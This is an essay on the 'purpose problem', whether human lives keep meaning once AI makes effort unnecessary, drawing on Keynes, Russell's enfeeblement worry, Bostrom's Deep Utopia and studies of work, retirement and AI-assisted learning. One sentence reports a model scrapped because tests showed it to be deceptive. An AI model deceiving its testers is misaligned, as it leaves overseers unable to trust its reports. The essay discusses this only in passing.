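# The purpose problem: human meaning when AI makes effort unnecessary

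## Keynes: what people would live for once the economic problem was solved

The purpose problem is the question of whether people would still have reasons to strive, and meaningful lives, once nobody needed their effort. Artificial intelligence makes the question pressing, since machines that did every job better and more cheaply would leave people with very little they had to do. The British economist John Maynard Keynes had already asked it in 1930, in an essay about compound interest, and his version is still a common starting point.

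The purpose problem is separate from the more familiar worries about AI. If a machine takes a worker's job, a government can replace the lost wage. Poverty depends on who gets how much, and AI systems that harm people or escape their control are a problem for engineers and lawmakers. Even if the machines were safe, output were enormous and everybody received a generous share, people would still have to find something worth doing each day, and it is not obvious what that would be.

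More money would probably not give people something to live for. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, by the economist Betsey Stevenson, compares answers to two survey questions from around the world. Satisfaction with life rises steadily with a country's income, but across 132 nations, people in poor countries reported more often than people in rich ones that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. That gap disappears once researchers account for religion, so wealth may not destroy meaning, but it does not seem to supply much of it either.

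The purpose problem rests on a distinction between two kinds of reason for doing something. Digging a well has instrumental value because it is a means to something else, in this case water. Singing in a choir is valuable mostly for its own sake. Many activities are valuable in both ways. A doctor, for example, may love the craft of medicine and also want the patient to recover. If a machine can cure the patient, the doctor loses the instrumental reason but keeps the love of the craft, though that love may be weakened, because part of what the doctor loved was being useful. The answer to the purpose problem depends on how much of a life the remaining reasons can sustain.

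### From compound interest to a lost purpose

Keynes first gave his essay as a lecture at a boys' school in Hampshire in 1928 and spent two years revising it, according to Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*. By the time it appeared, the Great Depression had begun. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) told his readers to look past the Depression, though he warned them of a "new disease", technological unemployment, which arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this was a passing phase of adjustment, and worried instead about what would follow once the adjustment had succeeded.

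His argument runs as follows:

1. Steady growth will make people in the advanced countries four to eight times richer within a hundred years.
2. At that level people can satisfy their absolute needs, and will prefer to spend their remaining energy on other things.
3. So the economic problem, the struggle to produce enough to live on, will be over or nearly over.
4. Evolution shaped human impulses and instincts for that struggle.
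5. So the end of the struggle will deprive people of their "traditional purpose".

Keynes's growth forecast needs only modest rates, though it sounded wild in 1930. Income quadruples in a century if it grows by about 1.4 per cent a year, and it multiplies eightfold at about 2.1 per cent. Keynes took the world's capital to be growing at perhaps 2 per cent a year and technical efficiency at more than 1 per cent. He illustrated compounding with the £40,000 that Elizabeth I invested out of Francis Drake's stolen Spanish treasure. At 3¼ per cent, he reckoned, it would have grown by 1930 to roughly £4 billion, equal to all of Britain's foreign investments. His forecast also assumed no important wars and no important growth in population.

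The second premise rests on a division of human needs into absolute and relative. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs would lift them above their neighbours. Growth can satisfy everyone's absolute needs but not everyone's relative needs, which rise with the general level of wealth. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, but he expected that, for most people, they would not be strong enough to keep the economic struggle going.

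The fourth premise is the weakest as Keynes words it. Evolution fitted human beings for the struggle to survive, but that does not make survival their purpose in the sense of a reason to get up in the morning. Evolution also fitted people to crave sugar, and nobody concludes that a life with enough sugar has lost its point. The premise is stronger as a psychological claim that people have habits and drives that the need to earn a living has always occupied, and that they may suffer when nothing occupies them. Evidence could support or undermine that claim.

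As evidence, Keynes pointed to the wives of well-to-do men in England and America, who he wrote were already having nervous breakdowns because wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. Once they no longer had to cook and mend, they found the work too dull, but they could find nothing more amusing to do. He called the idle rich "our advance guard" because they already lived as everyone else eventually would, and he thought most of them had failed disastrously at it.

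Keynes gave no figures for either group, and his descriptions leave room for other causes. He describes the rich people who fail as having an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties". Perhaps they fail because they lack these ties, which a rich person can still have. Stevenson reads the history of the wives differently. She argues that women whom society kept out of paid work found meaning in relationships and community life.

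Keynes proposed a stopgap for the medium term. He thought the "old Adam" in people would go on wanting some work for many ages, so they should share whatever work was left and do more for themselves. Three hours a day, or a fifteen-hour week, would be enough to content most of them. Readers usually take this as a forecast of working hours in 2030. Bibow (2024) disputes that reading in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, arguing that Keynes describes a gradual process and sets no date for the shorter week. The text supports Bibow, since it presents the fifteen-hour week as a remedy for restlessness, a way to "put off the problem" of purpose.

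In the long run, Keynes expected people to live for "the art of life itself". He quotes an epitaph that an old charwoman wrote for herself, in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others do the singing in heaven. He objects that life there will be tolerable only for those who join in the singing, and that few people can sing. He thinks the peoples who keep the art of living alive will be able to enjoy abundance when it comes, an idea that the computer scientist Stuart Russell later used in his own warning about AI. Keynes says little about what the art consists of, except that its masters enjoy things directly and know how to spend an hour or a day well. He recommends making some "mild preparations" for it in the meantime.

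### Dread of losing purpose, and contempt for it

Having dreaded the loss of purpose, Keynes goes on a few pages later to make fun of it. "Purposiveness" is his word for caring more about the remote results of an act than about the act itself or its effects close by. The purposive man does not love his cat. He loves the cat's kittens, or really the kittens' kittens, and so on "to the end of cat-dom". Jam, for him, is always jam tomorrow. By pushing his interest forward into the future he tries to win a kind of immortality for what he does, and Keynes calls that immortality spurious. (The same passage contains an antisemitic aside about compound interest, which Bibow calls regrettable and flawed. Nothing in the argument depends on it.)

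Keynes can consistently see the loss of purpose as both a disaster and a cure. He makes a psychological claim, that ordinary people depend on striving and will cope badly without it, and an evaluative one, that striving was never worth depending on. Similarly, a man can be right to give up drink and also right to dread the first month. On this view, the danger lies in the transition, and people who grow up with abundance might escape it. Keynes does say that with a little more experience people will use their freedom far better than the rich of his day.

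Keynes's joke about the kittens applies to fewer people than his argument needs. It works against people who put off enjoyment forever, like the miser or the man who lives for his investments, but not against a nurse who cares more about the patient's recovery than about the quality of the bandaging. The nurse is working toward a result, but the result is close and matters for its own sake. Keynes half admits this. He writes that even when people no longer have good reason to pursue wealth for themselves, they may still sensibly pursue it for others. That leaves a good deal of useful effort in his future, as long as some people are still in need. His world is post-work, meaning that nobody needs a job but people still do things for themselves. It stops well short of the post-instrumental condition, in which human effort serves no practical purpose.

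### The forecast and the outcome

Keynes was right about growth. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, reports that Britain's real output per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, which is growth of about 2 per cent a year, near the top of the range Keynes needed. In Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century*, Pierre Lemieux calculates from official accounts that the United States figure for 2022 was 7.3 times the 1930 level. It reached that level despite a world war and a large rise in population, both of which Keynes had assumed would not happen. Growth of even 1 per cent a year after 2022 would bring it to 7.9 times by 2030.

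Working hours are another matter. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, Crafts finds, a fall of roughly a quarter. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780. Newer figures show no rush towards it. The Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training publishes the international series in JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), which covers men and women, full-time and part-time:

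| Country | Hours per worker, 2000 | Hours per worker, 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,880 | 1,796 | −4% |
| United Kingdom | 1,526 | 1,512 | −1% |
| Germany | 1,465 | 1,331 | −9% |
| France | 1,542 | 1,491 | −3% |
| Japan | 1,821 | 1,617 | −11% |

JILPT warns against using these figures to compare countries, though they are suitable for comparisons over time within one country. Still, the lowest figure in the table is about 70 per cent above 780 hours, and working hours in Britain have hardly changed this century.

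To explain why people who could afford more leisure did not take it, economists start from two effects of a higher wage. It makes people richer, so they can afford to work less (the income effect), but it also makes each hour off more expensive, because they give up more pay for it (the substitution effect). Keynes counted on the income effect and neglected the substitution effect. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, whose explanation Econlib summarises, think the habits of British gentlemen misled him. A gentleman living on rents and dividends loses no wages when he takes the afternoon off, so he is a poor model for someone paid by the hour.

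Other explanations concern what people want. New goods created new wants, advertising encouraged them, and people kept spending to keep up with one another. Keynes had noticed these relative needs but set them aside. Bibow adds that leisure itself became an industry. Keynes pictured free time as an alternative to consumption, but much of it became something else people earned money to pay for.

Crafts argues that much of the leisure Keynes predicted did arrive, but at the end of life. A twenty-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. His expected lifetime hours of leisure and unpaid household work combined rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that a fifteen-hour week would have produced a rise of 53 per cent, given the life expectancy that experts forecast in the 1930s. Leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, less than the 56.5 per cent Keynes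 would probably have expected, because men now do more household work. Long retirements also help explain long working weeks, since people have to save for them.

The failed forecast matters less to the purpose problem than one might think. Hours stayed long partly because an hour of human work kept getting more valuable. Machines that did everything better and more cheaply would end that, and with it the substitution effect, because people would give up little or no wage by staying at home. Everyone would then be in the same position as the gentleman with his dividends. Keynes's advance guard could therefore be a better guide to a century in which labour has no price than it was to the twentieth.

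### Do people without necessary work do badly?

The classic evidence that people want work for more than the wage comes from Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the slump of the 1930s. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published their study of it in 1933. One woman told them that the day she could go back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and that the wage was only part of the reason: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Testimony like hers is hard to dismiss, but the people of Marienthal had lost their incomes along with their work, which makes it difficult to interpret.

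In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in Bangladesh that separated the effects of work from those of pay. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees, who had fled Myanmar and could not legally take jobs, to three groups. One group got a job for eight weeks. About three days a week, for about two and a half hours a day, they walked round their part of the camp and tallied what their neighbours were doing. A second group received the same money for answering weekly surveys. A control group answered the surveys for a small fee.

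The researchers combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and several related measures into one index. The job raised the index by 0.21 units, while the cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. People with the job were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group. When the eight weeks ended, 69 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week for no pay, and most of those turned down money for an easier activity to do it.

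This result supports Keynes, including his stopgap of a fifteen-hour week, since the job helped even though it took up only seven or eight hours a week. The apparent reason it helped fits his view less well. Hussam and colleagues could not settle the mechanism, but they found little sign that the benefit came from company or from serving the community, and the job did not change how people otherwise spent their days. The notable change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. The cash group brought home just as much money without feeling this, so the gain seems to have come from earning the money. A hobby would fill the same hours but would probably not do the same for a person's standing at home.

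Retired people report less purpose than working people, according to a meta-analysis cited in the review *Purpose in Life in Older Adults*. This does not show that retiring reduces purpose, because poor health can both push people out of work and lower their spirits. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans, 2021) addressed this problem using a panel of 8,113 Americans. Social Security, the public pension, gives people incentives to retire that are unrelated to their sense of purpose. The study used those incentives to isolate the effect of retirement, and found that retiring raised people's sense of purpose substantially. The gain came mainly from people of lower social standing who had left jobs they disliked.

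So people who give up necessary work sometimes gain purpose, which Keynes's picture of a coming breakdown would not suggest. The later years of retirement do not look bleak either. Crafts cites British surveys from 2011 to 2015 in which average life satisfaction was higher at 65, 70 and 85 than at any age between 20 and 65.

The contrast between the refugees and the retired shows why involuntary unemployment is a poor guide to a society in which nobody needs to work. Cash can replace the lost wage, as it did in the camp, but an unemployed person has also lost, without choosing to, something that the neighbours still have. Choice seems to matter a great deal. Studies reviewed in *The Impact of Retirement on Happiness and Loneliness in Poland* link involuntary retirement to more loneliness and lower satisfaction with life. The refugees had even less choice. They could not move freely, only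 11 per cent had worked in the previous month, and they spent about eight hours of a typical day napping, sitting idle or the like. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings. If nobody had a job, lacking one would carry no shame, and people might organise clubs, schools and family life around something other than work.

Retirement also makes life without work look better than it would be. Pensioners have a working life behind them and are generally thought to have earned their rest, while a twenty-year-old in a world without work would have neither advantage. The Japanese idea of *ikigai*, the thing that makes one's life worth living, may be a better clue to how such a person would fare. In the Japanese government survey that Stevenson describes, people with a strong sense of *ikigai* volunteered and took part in their communities more often, and their income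 mattered much less. But volunteers are useful to somebody, and so are most of the retired. Crafts assumes, on the basis of American data, that British men do about two and a half hours more unpaid household work a week after they retire. Keynes relied on this kind of work when he said that people would be glad of "small duties and tasks and routines", but he never asked what would happen if machines took those over too.

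## Enfeeblement: Stuart Russell's case that people would stop learning

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, fears enfeeblement, the loss of human skill, knowledge and autonomy through dependence on machines. Beyond Keynes's fear that people would have nothing to do, Russell fears that they would be unable to do much after machines had served them well for a few generations.

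Russell is better known for warning that people may lose control of machines cleverer than they are, much as gorillas lost control of their future to humans. Enfeeblement can happen even when machines do what people ask, because people ask them to do too much. It also differs from unemployment. A retired engineer can still explain why a bridge stays up, while someone with a job may understand or control very little of their work. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) gives the example of a picker in an online-shopping warehouse. She is more productive than her predecessors, but algorithms decide where she stands and which item she picks up next.

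Russell fears a society in which nobody can do jobs like growing food or mending power lines, or notice when they have gone wrong. Relying on other people is not enfeeblement, because even though most people can't do these jobs, some can, and others know enough to notice mistakes.

### A trillion years of learning

Russell argues that every generation has had to learn how to keep civilisation running and then teach the next, because books can store knowledge but can't act on it. Machines that can do both could run civilisation by themselves, which would remove the practical reason for years of study. He expects that people would then stop studying, and he thinks this would be very hard to reverse.

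Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching so far. This is reasonable as a rough figure, since more than 100 billion people have lived and it requires an average of about ten years each. Many died as small children, but those who grew up spent well over ten years learning from their elders and teaching their young.

The number matters less than it seems to, though, because most of those years went on relearning the same things, such as how to speak and how to farm, and nobody would have to repeat them all. Russell writes that the learning would "in a real sense, be lost", but the machines would still have it and could presumably teach it. A single determined generation could relearn it. Russell's argument therefore depends on motivation, because the loss would be hard to reverse only if people no longer wanted to make the effort.

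In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell says societies reward learning with grades, accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because they need competent people, and less because of the Enlightenment. Once they stop needing competent people, he thinks the whole system of rewards might "decay very rapidly". As evidence that curiosity is not natural, he points out that children who grow up in the wild without human company do not write poetry or try to learn physics.

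This is a poor example because such children have missed out on language and on other people, so we can learn little from them about children who have both but no economic reason to study. Toddlers explore everything within reach without any incentive. Russell's case is stronger for the later stages of learning, which are long and often dull. Curiosity may get a child interested in the stars, but a student needs much more than curiosity to get through a third year of differential equations.

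Russell also argues that a person may see no point in years of arduous study when a machine already has the skill. If everyone reasons this way, humanity as a whole loses its autonomy. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting sensibly for themselves ruin something they share. This could happen even if everyone valued a capable humanity, because each person might leave the studying to others.

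Two stories show where this might lead. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", a vast Machine meets every human need. People spend their time on something like video calls and online lectures, and understand less and less about how the Machine works. Engineering turns into ritual, the Machine slowly breaks down, and nobody can repair it. In the film *WALL-E*, people live as passengers on an endless cruise run by machines.

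Russell uses the two almost interchangeably, but they describe different harms. Forster's people die because their machine fails. That is a good reason to keep some engineers, and a society could meet it with a few thousand volunteers or a better machine. The ship in *WALL-E* keeps its passengers fed and comfortable, so whatever is wrong with their lives would still be wrong if the machinery never failed. Only this second harm belongs to the purpose problem. Russell plainly thinks it is a harm. He told 80,000 Hours that a human race without purpose would be a disaster, and he put it in the same list as nuclear war and climate change. (The film is more hopeful than he is. Its captain gets curious about Earth, and the passengers go home and start planting.)

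### The cheerful twin and the work that is left

Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, in 2021, and the third was about work. According to a published summary, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, he explained automation using the example of a paintbrush, which his book covers more fully. With a brush one hair wide, painting a house would take thousands of person-years, so nobody hires a painter. As the brush gets wider, the price falls, and at ten centimetres most homeowners can afford the job and thousands of painters have work. Beyond that point, demand runs out. One person in charge of a hundred painting robots can finish a house in an hour, and very few painters are left. Technology can therefore create jobs in a trade for years and then destroy them. In the lecture, Russell predicted that general-purpose AI,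 meaning AI that can learn any task a person can do, would push nearly every sector into the stage where technology destroys jobs.

Economists usually reply that cheaper painting leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and that the painters find work supplying those. In the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell answers with a thought experiment in which everybody on Earth has a twin who is more cheerful, less hungover and happy to work for nothing. He thinks nobody would keep their job. The customers' spare money would go to firms that also employed twins.

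"None" may be too strong. If twins were scarce, employers would put them where they were most useful and hire people for the remaining work. But the wages for that work could be very low, and Russell notes that horses were replaced once mechanical transport cost less than their upkeep. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects the jobs of the future to be radically different. This is a serious point about the next few decades, but it does little to weaken the twin as a picture of the long run, which is what the purpose problem is about.

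Russell has since extended the argument to chief executives. In January 2026 he said that many modern jobs, including his own, consist of taking in language and producing language, and that shareholders would eventually replace chief executives with AI because competitors had already done so. He added that societies could reserve certain professions for humans by law, and that politicians would protect their own profession first.

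Russell thinks a basic income suits people who, in Keynes's terms, take direct enjoyment in things, but he doubts that most people are like that. Keynes treated striving as a habit that would fade, whereas Russell thinks it is often inseparable from enjoyment. Climbing Everest, for example, is different from being dropped at the top by a helicopter. Russell concludes that people will need something useful to do, and he expects most of them to find it in looking after one another.

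The jobs Russell has in mind include therapist, tutor, coach, companion and carer. In an interview with Robin Pomeroy of the World Economic Forum, he says humans have an advantage in these jobs because of shared experience. People who have hit a thumb with a hammer, lost a parent or been jilted know what it is like. But many of these jobs pay badly. Pomeroy's *The promises and perils of AI* reports Russell's comparison of a babysitter on $5 an hour with an orthopaedic surgeon on $5,000. The surgeon can draw on centuries of research into how to mend a leg, but there is no comparable science of how to make another person's life better. Russell wants such a science, with trained professions based on it, and expects it to take decades.

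This plan has two difficulties even before any evidence comes in. First, the twin in the thought experiment is a human being who has also hit a thumb with a hammer, so the twin would take the therapist's job too. Russell can keep the therapist employed only if real machines fall short of the twin in this respect. Second, the new science might remove the advantage it is supposed to build on. On Russell's account, humans are ahead because they know things about one another that nobody has written down. Developing a science of improving lives would mean writing them down, and machines could then learn them.

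Recent results are evidence against the idea that people are simply better than AI at dealing with people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Persuasion depends on judging what will move someone, though it isn't the same as care. *Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) tested something closer to care. Across four experiments, 556 people read replies to someone describing a personal experience. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of human writers, including trained crisis-line responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

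But people also care who is replying. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Participants read AI-written replies, and those who were told a human had written them found them more empathic and supportive. Some participants preferred to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI one immediately.

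Russell's wording allows for this, since he writes of services that only humans can provide "or which we prefer to be provided" by humans. The first group looks small and is shrinking. The second could last as long as people want company from someone who has lived a life like theirs, though it would be strange to make a career of advising clients who know that a machine gives better advice.

### A machine that will not tie your shoelaces

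Russell's remedy for enfeeblement comes from his general proposal for safe AI. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. By preferences he means a person's ranking of entire possible futures. He believes that people would not, in the long run, choose a future in which they had become helpless, so a properly designed machine would sometimes decline to help. He told 80,000 Hours that it might refuse to tie your shoelaces, as parents eventually do with a child.

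This sounds paternalistic, but Russell's defence is that the machine would be acting on the person's own values. A friend who hides a smoker's cigarettes at the smoker's request is not being paternalistic. Russell's machine, however, would have to infer the request from behaviour, and someone who accepts help every day looks very much like someone who wants it. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) addresses the general problem with an example from chess. A player who blunders did not want to lose, so a machine must allow for human limitations when it interprets what people do. That is reasonable, but it gives the machine wide latitude to decide which of our choices are mistakes. Some people might sincerely prefer a life of ease. On Russell's own principle, a machine could refuse to help them only for the sake of everybody else, to keep humanity as a whole capable. That may be justified, but it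 would require them to give up something they want for other people's benefit rather than their own.

The comparison with parents has another weakness. Parents stop tying their child's laces because the child will one day have to manage without them, but an adult with a reliable machine will never have to manage without it. Russell himself doubts that humanity's future is to be a child forever, partly because children cannot switch their parents off.

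People can switch machines off, however, or buy different ones. A company whose assistant makes customers do things for themselves will lose business to one whose assistant does not. Russell anticipates this in *If We Succeed*, where he writes that exertion is tiring and that short-sighted people may build machines "just a little more helpful" than they should be. He calls this a very slippery slope and offers a cultural solution, not a technical one. People would have to come to admire ability and independence and look down on self-indulgence, a little as the Spartans did. He says this would mean engineering human preferences on a global scale, perhaps with the help of superintelligent machines.

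This conflicts with another of his worries, that a system designed to satisfy preferences can do so by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell believes social media algorithms already do something similar when they make users more predictable. A machine could make people content to be helpless. He admits he has no good general answer. A ban on changing people's preferences would rule out education, and even reading the *Financial Times* changes what a person wants. He is confident that university is a good way to change someone and that a cult is a bad one, but he says moral philosophers will have to help explain the difference. Until they do, it is hard to say why a worldwide programme to make people want to learn would be acceptable and one to make them want to rest would not.

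All of this assumes that engineers can build machines that serve human preferences. Russell has lately sounded less sure that they can. Just after OpenAI scrapped a model in autumn 2026 because tests had shown it to be deceptive, he gave an interview that The Information published as *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

### Does using AI make people less able?

Parts of Russell's argument can now be tested. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version set up to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Compared with books and notes alone, the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the hinting version by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students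 who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used none, while students who had used the hinting version scored about the same as those who had used none.

Adults learning a new skill show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers use a software library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant did not work significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. Among those with the assistant, programmers who asked it to explain things scored far higher than those who let it write the code.

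Experts may lose skills that they already have. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. Still, these were experienced doctors, and the period after the change was only three months.

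AI can also teach very well. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in a well-run class and another at home with an AI tutor that the course staff designed. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time.

The studies suggest that people learn more when a machine makes them think than when it does the thinking for them. Russell would probably agree, since the chatbot that gives hints is much like his shoelace machine. But the Turkish students did not choose that chatbot, and if they could choose the night before homework is due, many would surely pick the one that gives answers.

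None of these experiments tests Russell's main claim, that over generations people would stop learning because they had no incentive to. The programmers' test took a single session, and even the longest study covered only months. Participants also kept their usual reasons to learn, since the students still had exams to pass and the doctors still had patients. Russell's prediction concerns people for whom passing exams would bring no practical benefit. It could come true even if AI tutors were perfect, because people might not bother to use them. If people still wanted to be good at things, it could turn out wrong even if chatbots were bad for homework.

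Chess is a longer test, though a narrow one. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and no human has had a practical reason to find the best move since. People still study the game for years, and they use the machines to get better at it. So people can keep learning a demanding skill for at least a generation after it stops being useful, when they enjoy it and have human rivals to beat. It is much less clear whether anyone would learn how a power grid works for those reasons if a machine ran it faultlessly, and that is the kind of knowledge Russell most wants people to keep.

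## Bostrom's solved world: when no human effort is needed for anything

In the future Keynes imagined, people still have some small jobs to do, and in Russell's they still look after one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future that needs neither. He became well known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI far more intelligent than people might go wrong. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that it goes right, to the point where human effort serves no practical purpose, and asks what life would then be for.

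In the book, a fictional, older Bostrom lectures for a week while students interrupt him, and the set reading includes the story of a space heater that inherits a fortune. Bostrom explained in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that he wrote the book to help readers think about the question with an open mind, rather than to argue for a thesis. He especially wanted to help anyone who may one day have to choose what kind of future to aim for. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, mostly enjoyed the unusual format but found that it often made Bostrom's conclusions hard to identify. Still, Bostrom is optimistic about life in such a world, provided people are willing to give up or rethink some of their values.

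### From no jobs to no effort

Bostrom imagines a solved world, in which technology and good government have removed practical problems. Such a world depends on technological maturity, which he defines as a level of control over nature "close to the maximum that could be achieved in the fullness of time".

The reasons for effort disappear in stages. A woman might grow vegetables for a living. In a post-work world, machines grow them so cheaply that nobody will pay for hers. She has an income anyway, and she keeps gardening because she likes fresh tomatoes and the digging keeps her fit. In a post-instrumental world, she loses those reasons too, since one machine can grow better tomatoes and another can keep her fit. She might still garden because it calms her or makes her more patient.

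The last stage removes even that. A world has plasticity if people can reshape it at will, and Bostrom expects human nature to become malleable too at technological maturity. The gardener would then have autopotency, the power to change her own body, mind and experiences directly. She could make herself calm and patient if she wanted to.

The problem is hard to avoid because each of these steps looks like an improvement. Nobody would keep childhood leukaemia in the world to give doctors work. But Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that improvements can add up to something unattractive, just as removing a wart improves a face but endless operations would ruin it. He compares practical necessities, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton because they hold a life in shape, and he wonders whether people without them would turn into "contented pleasure blobs".

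### Exercise, learning, shopping and parenting

Bostrom uses "shallow redundancy" to mean that people are not needed as workers, and "deep redundancy" to mean that their effort is unnecessary even in leisure, learning, exercise and care. How bad deep redundancy would be depends on what people want from these activities, which may be the result, the feeling, or having done the thing themselves.

Exercise is the simplest case. Hammerton describes Bostrom's example of nanobots, microscopic robots that condition the body during sleep. A runner who wants a strong heart can wake up with one, and an autopotent runner can have the good feeling that follows a long run without getting out of bed. But someone who wants to have run a marathon still has to run it herself, even if a machine could carry her over the finish line or give her a memory of the whole race.

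Learning is much harder to replace. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom describes what it would take to write a skill into someone's brain. A machine would have to read the state of perhaps trillions of synapses, the connections between brain cells, and work out what they encode. It would then have to find changes that add the skill without damaging other knowledge or altering the personality too much, and physically make them. Bostrom thinks this will require mature superintelligence, and that until then people will have to keep reading, thinking and practising.

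Once machines can put knowledge directly into people's minds, a student who wants to know Greek won't have to study it. This would cure the enfeeblement that Russell fears, since people would have the knowledge, but it would not give them back a reason to study. They would miss working things out. A mathematician might well object to being given a proof, though few students would mind getting the irregular verbs that way. Bostrom suggests that people might ration their remaining mysteries like bottles of a rare champagne, because ignorance could become scarce.

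Shopping would keep less of its appeal. A machine that knows a shopper's taste better than she does can find her a better coat than she would have found in an afternoon of looking. She may enjoy looking, but part of that enjoyment comes from thinking that this is how one gets a good coat. *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis's review in Arena Magazine, describes this pattern in the book: people often value an activity in large part for its results, even when they believe they value it for its own sake, and it loses its appeal when they no longer need it to get those results.

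Parenting is the most troubling case. Suppose an AI nanny is better than any human parent at teaching, comforting and changing nappies, and even has the kinds of faults that help a child grow. Davis points out that "D.I.Y. parenting", as Bostrom calls it, would then always do the child some harm. A parent who refused the nanny would be putting the satisfaction of doing the work personally ahead of the child's welfare, whereas a runner who refuses the nanobots wastes only her own time.

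Bostrom has an answer to this. He told Bi that replacing a parent with a superior robot would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship, even if the robot looked identical and nobody ever noticed the switch. If that is right, the robot does not deliver the whole result, because part of what a child has is a bond with this particular person. That seems correct for a child who already loves a parent, but the argument is weaker for a baby, who could form the first bond with the robot. It is also a better reason for parents to keep the relationship than to keep doing the work, since a parent can love a child and leave the nappy changing to a nanny.

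### The argument that striving would be pointless

The worry behind these cases can be written as a short argument:

1. In a solved world, people can reach every practical end without effort.
2. They can directly induce the pleasant states that effort now brings.
3. Striving has a point only if something depends on it.
4. So in a solved world, striving has no point.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. One exception is what Keynes called relative needs, since two billionaires cannot both own the world's longest yacht. Bostrom accepts this, and he does not define a solved world as one where everybody gets everything. But this scarcity would not give people a reason to work, because machines would build the yachts and nobody would pay the owners for labour that might earn them a longer one. Rivalry would give people a reason to exert themselves only when they compete at something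 that involves human effort, such as running.

Another exception, as Russell noted, is work that people prefer a human to do. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians. Politics may be the most promising, since people would still disagree about how to live together and might not accept machines settling those disagreements for them. But most people have never wanted to be politicians, and a solved world is unlikely to need more of them.

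The second premise is true of feelings as such, but some feelings are about something. To be proud of climbing a mountain, a person has to believe that she climbed it. A machine can give her that pride only along with a false belief, or as a warm sensation that isn't about anything. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly writes in *Book Review*, his review of *Deep Utopia*, that people in Bostrom's world need never feel that their lives are empty, but that their happy feelings might be mistaken, even contemptible. So the premise shows that people would not have to strive to feel good, but it does not show that feeling good was all they wanted.

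The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. If everything were valuable only as a means to something else, the chain of means would never end and nothing would have a point, so some things must be worth having or doing for their own sake. Someone who thinks only pleasant experiences are valuable in this way can accept the third premise, because the second then makes effort unnecessary, but someone who thinks singing or climbing can be worth doing for its own sake should reject the third. The argument therefore depends on an old disagreement, which technology will not settle, about whether anything matters besides experience.

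Rejecting the premise may not be much comfort in practice. The gardener might agree that gardening is worthwhile in itself and still find that she can't be bothered to go outside once the tomatoes no longer matter.

### A leisure culture, and the replies beyond it

Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is a relatively superficial problem. His solution is a leisure culture, which would teach people to live well without jobs. Hammerton quotes his list of things it would encourage, from spirituality and literature to sport, food and conversation. Schools would prepare children for free time instead of work. Chapman (2026), in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, is similarly relaxed about the end of jobs. He thinks only a minority find their work meaningful, while many others like the social contact but not the tasks. He suggests that a much improved version of village life could provide that contact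 without the work.

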